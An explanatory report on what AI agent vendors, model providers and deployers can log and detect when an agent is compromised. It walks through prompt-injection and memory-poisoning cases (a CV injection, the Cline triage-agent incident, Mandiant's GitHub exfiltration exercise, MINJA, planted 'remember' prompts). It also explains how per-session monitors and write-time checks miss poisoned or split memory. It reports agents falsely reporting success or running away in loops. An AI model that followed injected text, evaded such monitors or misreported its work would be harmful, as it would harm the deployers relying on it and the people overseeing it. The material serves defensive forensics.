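# Vendor visibility and audit logs for AI agent actions: what can and cannot be detected when an agent is compromised

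## The parts of an AI agent and what it means for one to be compromised

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts on the world through software tools such as a web browser, a mail account, a command line or a company's database. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers and sort incoming requests. To do this work, an agent reads documents that strangers may have written, often keeps notes between sessions, and holds credentials for other services. An attacker who gains control of any of these can use the agent to harm the people who rely on it. Whether anyone notices depends on records of the agent's actions, and several companies each keep only part of those records.

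### The agent loop

Most of an agent's parts are outside the model, in a program called the harness. It assembles the model's input, runs the tools and stores the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose command-line version runs on the user's computer.

A turn begins with a user's request, in this example for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness precedes the request with general instructions, a list of the available tools and their arguments, a note on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask first, any standing instructions the user has saved, and the current directory. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant.

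The harness sends all of this to the model provider, the company that runs the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Here the model calls the shell tool with a command that prints the README file. The model cannot open the file itself, so the harness runs the command, tags the output with the same identifier as the call, adds the call and its output to the conversation, and sends the longer conversation back. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user with no further tool call. A single turn can include hundreds of calls.

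The model retains nothing between these requests, so Codex resends the whole conversation every time. Bolin says one reason for this design is that it suits customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not keep their inputs and outputs after processing, subject to stated exceptions. When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in at once, the harness replaces it with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. The original text then survives only if something else has stored it.

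An agent can read a local file using only the user's own account on the machine. To push code to a hosting site or query a customer database, it needs a credential, which is a key, password or token that lets its holder act on a service. Where the credential is stored affects how easily an attacker can steal it. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a common arrangement in which the harness, the files and the credentials all share one container, an isolated environment for running software. Anthropic once built its own hosted agents that way. According to its *Scaling Managed Agents*, an attacker's text then only had to get the model to read its own surroundings to find the tokens. In the redesigned service, a tool call to an outside system goes to a proxy, which fetches the credential from a vault and makes the call, so the harness never handles the credential.

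The last step, which not every agent has, is to update memory. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines, keeps its memory mainly in plain text files. When a user says "remember this", the agent adds a line to a dated daily file. At the start of a session, the agent is instructed to read the two most recent daily files, and the software inserts a longer-term memory file directly into the system prompt, the standing instructions in the model's input. Gruber and Hilgert (2026) worked out these details in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis* by reading OpenClaw's source code and comparing disk images from before and after each action. Whatever gets into memory therefore comes back at the start of the loop, and some of it is treated as an instruction.

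### Who runs which part

Besides the model provider, there is the agent vendor, which supplies the harness or the finished product. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and connects it to data and accounts. The user gives the agent tasks, and tool providers run the outside services it acts on. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes similar roles and notes that a tool provider knows only about the outputs that concern its own service.

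One company can fill several of these roles, and different ones for different customers. A summary of an Anthropic talk by AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, describes three arrangements. A Messages API customer sends input to the model, receives its output, and builds the loop and everything around it. The Claude Agent SDK adds a ready-made harness, which the customer must host. Under Managed Agents, Anthropic runs the loop, the sandbox in which code executes, the credentials and the session records, while the customer handles the product and the task. Anthropic provides the model in all three, but as "the vendor" it runs much more of the system under Managed Agents than under the Messages API.

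The division can also exist within a single agent. Codex's shell tool runs on the user's machine, its web search comes from OpenAI's servers, and users can add other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside software. Bolin points out that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool, so MCP tools have to enforce their own limits.

### Telemetry, logs, traces and alerts

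Telemetry is the data a system emits about its own operation. This definition comes from the *Observability primer* of OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source toolkit for collecting telemetry. A log entry is a timestamped message that, on its own, often lacks context, such as which request caused it. A trace supplies that context by linking the entries from one task under a shared identifier as the task passes from one service to the next.

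The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, including accesses and operations. For agents, it helps if the log is also retained and shows who did what, when and with what authority. An alert is a signal, generated from telemetry, that calls for a response from a person or another system. Keeping an audit log does not guarantee that an alert will be raised.

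Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, used a Salesloft chatbot called Drift, which held a credential for Cloudflare's customer records at Salesforce. An attacker broke into Salesloft's systems, took the credential and logged in on 12 August 2025. Over the next few days the attacker listed the types of record available, counted the accounts and looked up the limits on automated requests. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in a little over three minutes, then deleted the export job. Cloudflare (2025) later reconstructed all of this from the remaining logs, in places to the second, but it began responding only on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft told it about the misuse. The company now advises others to monitor for large data exports and logins from unfamiliar locations. Either rule, applied to logs of this kind, might have produced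 an alert nearly a week sooner.

### Four conditions that can look alike

An agent is compromised when an attacker controls some or all of its behaviour, memory or credentials. This definition covers three separate situations, and people easily mistake a fourth for one of them.

An attacker can mislead an agent through text that it reads while working, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines it as instructions in outside content influencing the agent although the source of that content has no authority to direct it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with the first systematic account. In an example from David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a job applicant hides a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's screening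 system to approve the candidate. The article compares this with a similar weakness in databases, which engineers fixed by making the database engine treat user input strictly as data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including both the employer's instructions and the applicant's CV. Training and careful labelling can make an injection less likely to work, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever prevent it entirely.

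In memory poisoning, an attacker gets a false fact or an instruction into the agent's stored notes, and the agent acts on it in a later session. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that an agent can keep relying on a corrupt premise long after its original source is gone.

An attacker who has stolen an agent's token can call the service directly, as the intruder at Salesforce did, without involving the model or the harness.

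The remaining condition involves no attacker. An agent may malfunction or pursue a legitimate request in a way the user never intended. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* relays a case from the security firm Mandiant in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour. Much of the public evidence from 2026 is of this type, with AI laboratories' own agents exceeding their limits. These cases help show what logs can reveal about an agent's actions, but they are weaker evidence about attackers, who may try to avoid notice.

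Suppose a sales agent emails a customer list to an outside address. It may have followed an instruction on a web page it had just read. A note planted in its memory a week earlier may have identified the address as the company's auditor. Or the user may have asked it to "share the list with the partner", and it picked the wrong partner. In all three cases, the harness makes the same call, with the same tool, arguments and credential, and the mail service receives the same message. Someone who stole the mail token could also send that message, but the harness would then have no log entry for it.

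| Condition | Harness's record of actions | Service's record | What could tell it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misled by injected text | The call | The call, under the agent's credential | Hostile text in what the agent read beforehand |
| Agent with poisoned memory | The same call | The same | The stored note, and where it came from |
| Agent exceeding its limits, no attacker | The same call | The same | A request or an error that accounts for the call, and no hostile source |
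| Stolen credential used elsewhere | No entry | The same account and operation, perhaps from an unfamiliar address | A call at the service with no counterpart in the harness |

An attack can differ very little from the agent's normal work. *CounterSteer* (2026), a paper on defences against injection, separates attacks that make the agent call a tool the attacker chose from attacks that keep the legitimate tool and change one argument. In the second type, a payment agent still makes a payment when it should, and only the account number is wrong. *AttriGuard* (2026) similarly sorts attacks by whether the malicious task needs tools that the user's task does not. If the malicious task needs no extra tools, an investigator reading the sequence of tools will find none missing or added.

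Investigators, then, must tell these conditions apart mostly from the record of inputs, which tends to be less complete than the record of actions. OpenClaw's session files pair every tool call with its result, so a hostile web page may well survive there. But Gruber and Hilgert found that the program does not store the full input as the model received it, and that its memory files may have changed between the incident and the examination. A poisoned note in memory is therefore harder to prove than a hostile page. Running the agent again does not settle the question either, because the same inputs can lead to different actions.

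One of these conditions can also lead to another. In December 2025 Cline, which makes a coding agent, set up a second agent to sort issue reports filed on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run shell commands. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) explains that an attacker could therefore put instructions in a report's title and have the agent run code that planted files in a cache shared with Cline's nightly release process, which had access to the company's publishing credentials. A researcher reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did nothing until he made it public on 9 February. In the rush to replace its credentials, Cline deleted the wrong token. On 17 February somebody used the token that still worked to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which stayed up for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw on users' machines without their consent.

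The payload was harmless, and it is still uncertain how the token was stolen. The AI Incident Database lists prompt injection only as the reported route, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method. If it was prompt injection, the incident began with a misled agent and ended with a stolen credential. The injection would have left traces in the sorting agent's runs, and the misuse of the credential would have left traces at the package registry.

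### Why permission does not settle the matter

Checking an agent's actions against a list of what it may do can miss a compromise. In an exercise that Help Net Security also describes, Mandiant's testers persuaded a company's internal assistant, which managed its code, that it was taking part in an authorised security test. They gave it a token for their own GitHub account, and the assistant copied sensitive internal code and pushed it there. GitHub was an approved destination, and the assistant never needed access it didn't have.

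A permission list specifies whether an agent may use a given tool on a given destination, but not whose wishes the agent is serving when it does so. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore treats injection as a way around authorisation, because an outsider causes the agent to use its legitimate authority. Security engineers have long called a program a confused deputy when a less privileged party gets it to exercise its privileges. David C calls language models "inherently confusable", a weakness that designers can contain but not remove.

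A narrower list that approved only the company's own GitHub accounts would have stopped Mandiant's testers. The push would have failed, and the failed call would have been worth an alert. Tight permissions also limit the damage, because an attacker can't make an agent send email if it has no way to do so. They do much less against an attacker who needs only the tools and destinations that the job requires, such as one who has the agent put a false figure in a report to the right person. A call outside the list is also ambiguous, because an agent that no one has attacked may attempt the same call out of error or excessive persistence.

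Stricter permissions would make attempts to exceed them more informative. David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing someone's material, it has only that person's privileges. An attempt to use a higher privilege just after reading a stranger's email would then be a strong sign of trouble, whatever the cause. But the rule would remove much of the appeal of an email assistant, which can otherwise read a stranger's message and then act on it in the owner's calendar or files, with the owner's authority.

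## What each party can see of an agent's actions

A company uses an agent to read mail from suppliers, keep notes about them between sessions, and pay invoices through an online accounting service with a token issued by the company. An attacker posing as the company's paper supplier emails the agent, says that the supplier has changed banks, and gives a new account number. The agent saves the number in its notes. Two weeks later, a genuine invoice arrives from the supplier, and an employee tells the agent to pay it. The harness loads the saved notes into the model's input, the model requests a payment to the attacker's account, and the harness submits it. The token is valid, the amount is correct, and the employee did ask for the payment.

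### Five records of one payment

The email host has the attacker's message, including its sending address, route and arrival time, and may also have a record of when the assistant opened it. No other record is better evidence that there was an attacker. But the host has no record of the note or the payment, and suppliers do change banks, so the message may not have looked odd when it arrived.

The accounting service has the payee, the account number, the amount, the time and the token. If it compares the payment with earlier ones, it will find that the account number is new for this supplier. That is a reason to question the payment, but the service can't answer the question itself because it has no copy of the email or the note.

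The model provider received the requests from both sessions. The first session's requests contained the email and the model's call to save the note, and the second's contained the note, the invoice, the employee's instruction and the payment call. Even if the provider kept all of this, it would have to connect sessions two weeks apart, and the note may not mention the email it came from. The provider also doesn't have the supplier's real bank details to check the payment against.

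How much the agent vendor can see depends on where the harness runs. If the vendor hosts the assistant and stores its memory, it could look up which session wrote the note, but if the software runs on the customer's own servers, the vendor may have no record of either session.

The deployer can access more evidence than any other party because it owns the mailbox, the accounting account and the assistant, and it can call the supplier. But if it did not log the harness, it will find an email and a payment two weeks apart, with no record of how one led to the other.

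### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sorts investigations by what the investigator can obtain. White-box access includes the model's trained weights, the training data and the pipeline that produced them. Grey-box access covers the deployment, including prompts, logs, stored documents, tool-call traces and configuration, but not the weights. Black-box access gives only inputs, outputs, timing and externally visible behaviour.

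In the paper's running example, a financial firm's assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm, with grey-box access, can match its logs against prompts and stored documents and replay the parts it controls. The model provider, with white-box access, can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. A regulator with black-box access has to probe the system from outside or study a substitute model, and can be much less confident of its conclusions.

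In the purchasing case, the weights would help an investigator very little, because the model treated a false fact in its input as it normally would. The useful evidence is all grey-box and consists of the note, the session in which it was written, and the email in that session. A provider can have complete access to its model and hardly any to the customer's harness. Dehghantanha and Homayoun allow for such mixtures because they define access by the evidence investigators hold, not the kind of organisation they work for. They also point out that the assembled input, which would show the note alongside the payment request, is rarely kept, and that investigators have no standard way to obtain evidence from a provider.

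### Proposed calls and executed calls

A provider has a record of each tool call its model requests and any result the harness reports. Between the request and the report, the harness may have asked the employee for approval and been refused, changed an argument, hit an error or made the call twice. A faulty tool can return a success message without doing anything, and an attacker who controls the harness can report any result.

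Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, as it stood on 13 November 2026, describes the transcripts of employees' sessions that business customers can fetch. When a session runs on an employee's machine, Anthropic builds the transcript from the requests that reach its servers. The transcript therefore covers the requests to Claude and Claude's replies, "not what occurred on the device". If the software on the machine supplies an earlier assistant message that Anthropic cannot match to any response it captured, the transcript labels the message as asserted by the client, meaning that Anthropic has not verified who wrote it. Results from local tools get no such label, although they always come from the machine.

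In the sample transcript in Anthropic's documentation, a user asks Claude to fix a failing test, and Claude reads the test file and then reports having made the update. The transcript contains no edit call. The sample is presumably abridged, but a reviewer who saw a real transcript like it could not tell whether the file had changed.

In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security firm NormCyber, advises businesses to log every action at the system level, in a store the agent cannot alter, and to check the agent's summary against that log. He recommends this because an agent will sometimes delete data or change a setting that nobody meant it to touch and then report that the task succeeded. In the purchasing case, the provider's record is good evidence that the model requested a payment, but an investigator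 has to check the accounting service to find out whether money moved.

The provider has first-hand evidence for tools it runs itself. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, in a copy from 25 November 2026, separates tools that run on Anthropic's side, such as code execution, from those that run in the customer's environment, which include its shell, text-editor and memory tools. A company that builds its purchasing assistant with the memory tool therefore stores the poisoned note itself, and Anthropic receives the note only when the harness includes it in a request.

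The table compares four arrangements, including one that uses an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Each entry lists who could have access to the information, whether or not they keep it.

| | Agent hosted by its vendor | Customer's harness calling a model API | Coding agent on a user's machine | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Vendor | Provider, and the deployer if it logs them | Provider, and files on the machine | Deployer only |
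| Tool arguments | Vendor | Provider has those the model proposed, deployer those the harness sent | Provider has those the model proposed, and local logging can record the call | Deployer only |
| Tool results | Vendor | Deployer, and the provider as the harness reports them | The machine, and the provider as the software reports them | Deployer only |
| Actual execution | Vendor inside its own sandbox, outside services for the rest | Deployer and outside services, and the provider for tools it runs | The machine and outside services | Deployer and outside services |
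| Memory | Vendor, if it stores the memory | Deployer, and the provider for notes loaded into a request | Files on the machine, and the provider for notes loaded into a request | Deployer only |
| Credential use | Vendor's proxy, if it has one, and the outside service | Deployer and the outside service | The machine and the outside service | Deployer and the outside service |

A vendor that hosts the whole agent has the best chance of reconstructing the purchasing case on its own. Anthropic, for example, keeps Managed Agents transcripts until the customer deletes them, so it could in principle find both sessions.

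With a self-hosted open-weight model, the company that trained the model receives no data, so it cannot warn anyone. The evidence is on the deployer's own disk. OpenClaw gives an idea of what such a disk might contain, although many people run it with a model from an outside provider. Gruber and Hilgert found that it saves old copies of its settings, separate logs of scheduled tasks, and session transcripts that include the model's reasoning. Other runtime logs go to a temporary folder and may soon disappear. The credentials are in the same hidden folder as the transcripts, so an attacker who gets the agent to run commands under the user's account may be able to steal them and edit the evidence.

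### What Anthropic gives business customers

Anthropic's audit log, available only on its Enterprise plan, records account administration. *Access audit logs* lists events such as sign-ins, invitations, file uploads, and the creation or deletion of a conversation, with the user, network address and device where available. An export goes back 180 days and leaves out the titles and contents of chats. None of the listed events is a tool call. If an employee ran the purchasing assistant in Claude, this log might show only that the employee had signed in and started a conversation.

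A second product, the Compliance API, has a similar activity feed, which Anthropic keeps for six years. It also gives Enterprise customers the text of conversations. Anthropic's *Compliance API 常见问题*, the Chinese edition of its FAQ, explains that the feed contains no activity from before the customer first turned it on. If an administrator turns it off, Anthropic records that change and nothing more until someone turns it on again, and nobody can recover the missing activity. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a training page, adds that transcripts of sessions on employees' machines also depend on this setting.

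Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, used to be missing from all of these records. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* still warned that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, the Compliance API or data exports, and told customers who needed an audit trail not to use it for regulated work. By 11 August, Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* had announced test coverage of both products. The November documentation includes Cowork sessions on the user's machine and in the cloud. So the warning is out of date for Enterprise customers who have turned on the Compliance API. Businesses on the Team plan still have neither the audit log nor the Compliance API.

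For a local session, the transcript contains the user's prompts, Claude's replies, the tool calls and the text of their results. Anthropic stores it for six years unless the customer has set another period, or for 30 days if the customer's account is set up for US health-privacy rules. Transcripts of cloud sessions have no default retention limit.

The transcript omits some of what the agent read, which is mostly what investigators need to know to find an attack. Images, PDFs and web search results appear only as placeholders. If the false bank details came in a PDF that the software sent directly to the model, the reviewer would see that there was a PDF but not what it contained. The transcript cuts off long tool results at 10,000 bytes unless the reviewer asks for more. It also omits the system prompt and the tool definitions. Standing instructions from a project file do appear, but under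 the same role as the user's own messages, so a reviewer could mistake a planted instruction for something the employee typed.

Some sessions are missing from the central record entirely. As of November 2026, these include sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when a developer signs in with an API key, uses it through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, or runs it in Anthropic's own cloud. The record can therefore include one developer's sessions and omit those of a colleague doing the same work with the same agent.

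Companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's API get much less. *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* (copy from 25 November 2026) states that these customers can retrieve administrative events, such as the creation of an API key, and events affecting files, but not prompts or model responses. If the purchasing assistant were such an agent, the Compliance API would not return the email, the note or the payment call, and the deployer would have a record of them only if it had logged them itself.

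Anthropic also lets customers stream telemetry to their own systems as the agent works. According to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, Cowork's events cover tool calls, files read or changed, and whether a person approved each action or it went ahead automatically. In the purchasing case, an investigator could use the approval entry to learn whether the employee had a chance to check the account number. For tool results, though, the telemetry includes only details such as their size and whether the call succeeded.

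### What OpenAI gives business customers

OpenAI's equivalent is the Compliance Logs Platform, from which business customers can download log files that OpenAI describes as immutable. In *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*, OpenAI announced on 11 December 2025 that the platform would include logs of administration, sign-ins and the use of Codex. The range has since grown, and Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform*, the documentation for a tool that copies these logs into a customer's database, also lists logs of conversation messages, custom agents and connected apps.

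The log entries for Codex contain the prompt, response, user, time, model and session identifier, according to *Codex Enterprise Analytics and Compliance APIs* (Vaughan, May 2026). Enkrypt AI, a security vendor whose product reads the logs, says they also include Codex's tool calls, the instructions given to custom agents, the queries sent to connected apps and the results returned. Those results could well include a hostile document, so they are valuable to an investigator.

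The gaps resemble Anthropic's. Vaughan notes that the logs cover Codex only when the user signs in through ChatGPT, and Enkrypt AI warns that the logs leave out applications a company's developers build on OpenAI's API. So with both vendors, a business has a better central record of the agents it buys than of the agents it builds.

The records differ most in how long they last. OpenAI keeps these logs for 30 days and tells customers who want to keep them longer to download them continuously. Suppose the paper supplier asks about its unpaid invoice three weeks after the fraudulent payment. By then, the session in which the assistant saved the false number is five weeks old, past the 30-day limit. Unless the customer had been downloading its logs, it would find the payment on OpenAI's platform but not the email that caused it.

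### Recording an agent on the user's machine

A deployer can fill some of these gaps by recording a local agent's actions on the machine where it runs. Elastic, which makes search and security software, did this for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The ordinary security software on Elastic's laptops was of limited use for this because an agent's commands run under the developer's account and look like the developer's own.

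Cursor can run a program the customer chooses at certain points in the agent's work, called hooks, such as before the agent runs a shell command, when it reads a file, or when it calls a tool over MCP. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes a script of about 280 lines that runs at each hook and records the time, user, machine, session, tool, command and file path. Other software then copies the entries to a central database. Elastic rolled out the script in May 2026 and collected more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines in the following two months.

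At some hooks, Cursor waits for permission before it continues, so a script could block dangerous actions. Elastic's script allows every action and only logs it. It approves each action before writing the log entry so that a logging fault never delays the developer. Such a fault may occasionally leave an entry missing, so not every gap in the log is a sign of tampering.

Elastic found that file reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one. It also found more than 300 MCP servers in use, 86% of them by only one or two people. Previously, it had known only about the servers that staff remembered to mention. An investigator may need records from any of these servers, and a company can't request records from a service it doesn't know its agents use.

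The script does not record file contents, prompts or model responses. Elastic acknowledges that an agent following injected instructions would therefore be detectable only through its actions. If the purchasing assistant ran in Cursor, the log could show that it called the payment tool, and when, but not the email or why it used that account number.

Developers with administrator rights can also remove the hooks or edit the log before the software copies it. Elastic therefore treats it as a warning when a machine is active but its events have stopped. Hooks can also fail to start. Cursor reads their settings only when it opens, so at first Elastic's deployment looked complete on every machine while no events arrived. If a company installs the hooks through its Cursor business account, they don't cover a developer who signs in with a personal account.

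### What zero data retention costs

Under zero data retention, Anthropic's automated checks can still examine each request as it passes through, but nobody at the company can review it later. In the purchasing case, the first session looks like routine record-keeping and the second like a routine payment. Only comparing the two would raise suspicion, and Anthropic could not do that because it would not have retained them.

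Even under zero data retention, Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag them, and it keeps data where the law requires. Some features, such as batch processing, are not covered because they cannot work without storage. Managed Agents are not covered either, unless the customer hosts them. A customer that signs up for zero data retention and then switches on one of these features gets no error message, but the data that feature handles is no longer covered.

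Zero data retention does not stop the customer from keeping its own copy. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code stores transcripts as plain text on the user's machine for 30 days by default. With zero data retention and no other logging, that may be the only copy. Local sessions under zero data retention are also missing from the Compliance API, and a reviewer who requests one gets the same error as for a session that never existed.

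From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required 30 days' data retention for its most capable models on every platform that offers them. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that this is because some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as espionage and extortion campaigns, or a user sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. In all these cases the person using the model is the attacker, and a system that looks for such people would not necessarily notice a customer whose agent had been deceived. Comparing requests over time would be just as useful for detecting a poisoned memory, but an attacker who can wait five weeks would outlast the 30-day retention period.

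Customers objected to the data retention rule. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported on 2 September that it had made it difficult for businesses to use these models with sensitive information. Anthropic responded with a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will store the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can have zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* notes that Anthropic's software will still be able to check the stored data for misuse. The customer will decide how long to keep the data. In late November, Anthropic's documentation still required 30 days' retention for these models, except where Anthropic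 had expressly authorised zero data retention.

The new system should leave more evidence than zero data retention does, because the prompts and responses still exist. But an intruder who has taken over the customer's cloud account, perhaps with a credential stolen from an agent, may be able to delete that evidence.

### Encryption keys and hidden reasoning

Some customers hold the encryption keys to their own data. This protects them if the vendor is breached and lets them cut off the vendor's access, but they can also lose access themselves. While the key is disabled or unreachable, Anthropic's Compliance API still lists local sessions but cannot return their contents. Someone who controls the key could therefore temporarily block an investigation without deleting anything.

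According to Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, the company sometimes preserves specific content outside the control of the customer's encryption key, for instance when a safety review has confirmed severe harm and an investigation is in progress. Each time, it records this in the customer's activity feed.

Logs may also lack the model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it may write out before acting. In the purchasing case, these might have included a remark that the supplier's account number came from the saved notes, which would have led an investigator to the memory. Anthropic's transcripts never include these steps, for local or cloud sessions. Where a provider gives its customers only a summary of the reasoning, the customer's own log can contain no more than that summary. The loss is limited, because the note and the email would be better evidence than written reasoning, which is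 the model's own account and may leave out what influenced it.

### The case for keeping less

The strongest reason to keep fewer records is that they can contain credentials and personal data, which Anthropic warns are not masked in its transcripts. Six years of transcripts would be an attractive target for an intruder like the one who copied Cloudflare's support cases. For a hospital or a bank, sending them to an outside company for storage may be a risk even if no one ever breaks in.

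Employees have an interest too, because a record of an agent's work also shows how the person using it works. Elastic limited access to its hook data to a small team and, before the rollout began, published a description of what it would collect. It believes its engineers accepted the scheme because it left out prompts and file contents, and it met no objection in principle. A fuller log would have been more useful against prompt injection, but staff might have resisted it or found ways around it.

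Restricting who may view stored data can address some of these concerns without deleting the data. Anthropic says its staff can read data retained under the 30-day rule only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and that reviewers cannot alter the log of their access. Eligible API customers can receive a log entry each time an Anthropic staff member views their content. The entry usually includes a reason and a department but not the person's name, and it can take two business days to arrive. Automated checks produce no entries, and the log does not cover Cowork or the Enterprise chat product.

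Customers can also be more selective about what they keep. An investigator reconstructing the purchasing case would need the saved note, the date it was written, the email it came from and the payment based on it. Customers can keep these records without storing six years of every employee's conversations, but the harness has to record each note's source when saving it.

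## Poisoned memory and the traces it leaves

Poisoned memory does harm only when an agent takes in an attacker's material, saves something from it, retrieves the saved text in a later session, and acts on it. The purchasing assistant did all of this within two weeks. Each stage can leave evidence, but ordinary logs tend to cover the intake and the final action better than the saving and retrieval, because many agents write and read memory without making a tool call.

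### Four stages in a real campaign

Businesses have already tried memory poisoning on the public. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to plant advertising in an assistant's memory. The companies had put the links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, and some also went out by email. Clicking a link opened the reader's own assistant with instructions already filled in to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, including one security vendor, but a thief could use the same method.

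The first stage left good evidence in this case because the link contains the whole prompt. Microsoft published queries that search a company's emails, Teams messages and link-click records for assistant links containing words such as "remember" or "trusted". A match in the click records shows that an employee opened the link, but not that the assistant saved anything. The queries cover only the last 30 days.

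Investigators often have less evidence because a hostile web page can change or disappear after an agent has read it. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) demonstrates attacks in which outside content leads ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to store an invented fact about the user. That fact stays in memory after the content is gone.

At the second stage, the evidence is the saved memory. Microsoft 365 Copilot lists saved memories in its settings, where the user can read and delete them. But a user who finds a company listed there as a trusted source may not connect it with a button they clicked weeks ago.

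Microsoft illustrates the last two stages with a hypothetical finance chief who asks an assistant to compare cloud suppliers. The assistant strongly recommends the company that planted the note, and the finance chief signs a contract worth millions. The conversation log would contain the question and the recommendation, but it would not show why the assistant preferred that supplier unless the assistant's maker also logged which memories went into the model's input.

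Microsoft does not say how often the planted prompts worked, only that their effect varied between assistants and over time. It has added protections to Copilot, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. The campaign is therefore good evidence that outsiders are trying to write to assistants' memories, but weak evidence of how many they have changed.

### How the kind of memory affects the record

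An agent with an explicit memory tool saves a fact by calling the tool, and the harness can log the call with its arguments. If the agent also has to call a tool to retrieve the fact, the harness can log that call too. This arrangement leaves the clearest record of any, but if the log keeps only tool names, an investigator would learn that the agent saved a fact at 10:14 but not what the fact was.

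Other agents get their memories from automatic summaries. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, shows how an attacker can exploit this in Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. The attacker tricks a user into having the agent open a malicious web page. Text on the page manipulates the step that summarises the session, so the attacker's instructions end up in the summary. The service stores the summary and includes it in the prompts that direct the agent in later sessions. Unit 42 presents this as a proof of concept, which shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed.

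The agent in that attack doesn't have to call a tool to save anything, so a log of its tool calls may not show the write. An investigator would have to work from the visit to the page, the stored summary, and the later prompt that included it, if anyone kept that prompt. Searching memory for the attacker's exact words could also fail, because a model wrote the summary and may have rephrased them.

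With a retrieval database, the software looks up the stored records most similar to the current task and adds them to the model's input. Some agents store their own past work this way, as examples to follow. MINJA, an attack that Dong and colleagues published in 2025, uses only queries to get the agent to log a corrupted example of its work, which the software retrieves when a similar task comes up. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) relays the claimed results: the corrupted records got into memory more than 95% of the time for every agent and dataset tested, and the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on most datasets. It adds that most of the tests took place in idealised or controlled settings.

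A corrupted record of this kind may well survive in the database. Working out whom it affected is harder, because the software retrieves it only for some tasks. An investigator needs a log of what each search returned, which the database's contents don't provide.

Some attacks on databases would be easy to spot. In a demonstration called Zombie Agents, malicious web pages get an agent to store instructions that change its later behaviour. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that the attack works on a retrieval database only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times. Software that removes duplicates would defeat it, and anyone who looked through the database would notice the repetition.

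Plain files, such as OpenClaw's notes or the standing instructions in a coding project's folder, can be the hardest to interpret. Microsoft treats such files as memory that needs protecting in its guidance on securing agent memory. An agent can change one with an ordinary edit or shell command, so the log will show a file operation not labelled as a memory write. A person or another program can also change the file without involving the harness. Unless the folder is under version control, which stores each earlier version and who changed it, the investigator may have only the latest text and the time of the last change. The harness may then load the file at the start of a session without any tool call, as OpenClaw does with its longer-term memory.

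### Cause and effect in different sessions

A monitor that checks each session separately can easily miss a poisoned memory, because each session may look routine, as both did in the purchasing case. Even if a payment or email in the later session looks odd, the text that caused it comes from the agent's memory, which the harness may treat as more trustworthy than a web page. Defences against prompt injection mostly scan outside material for hostile text. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a systematic study of these attacks, found that these defences only partly cover memory poisoning. It also found that agents designed to save and retrieve a lot do better on long tasks but give attackers more openings.

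Attackers can also split an instruction across several entries for the agent to combine later. Each entry is harmless alone, so a check on each new entry would have little to flag. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning attacks, found that checks made when the agent saves an entry become much less effective once attackers go beyond corrupting an entry directly. The other attacks it covers include corruption built up from several parts and entries that stay dormant until a particular context triggers them.

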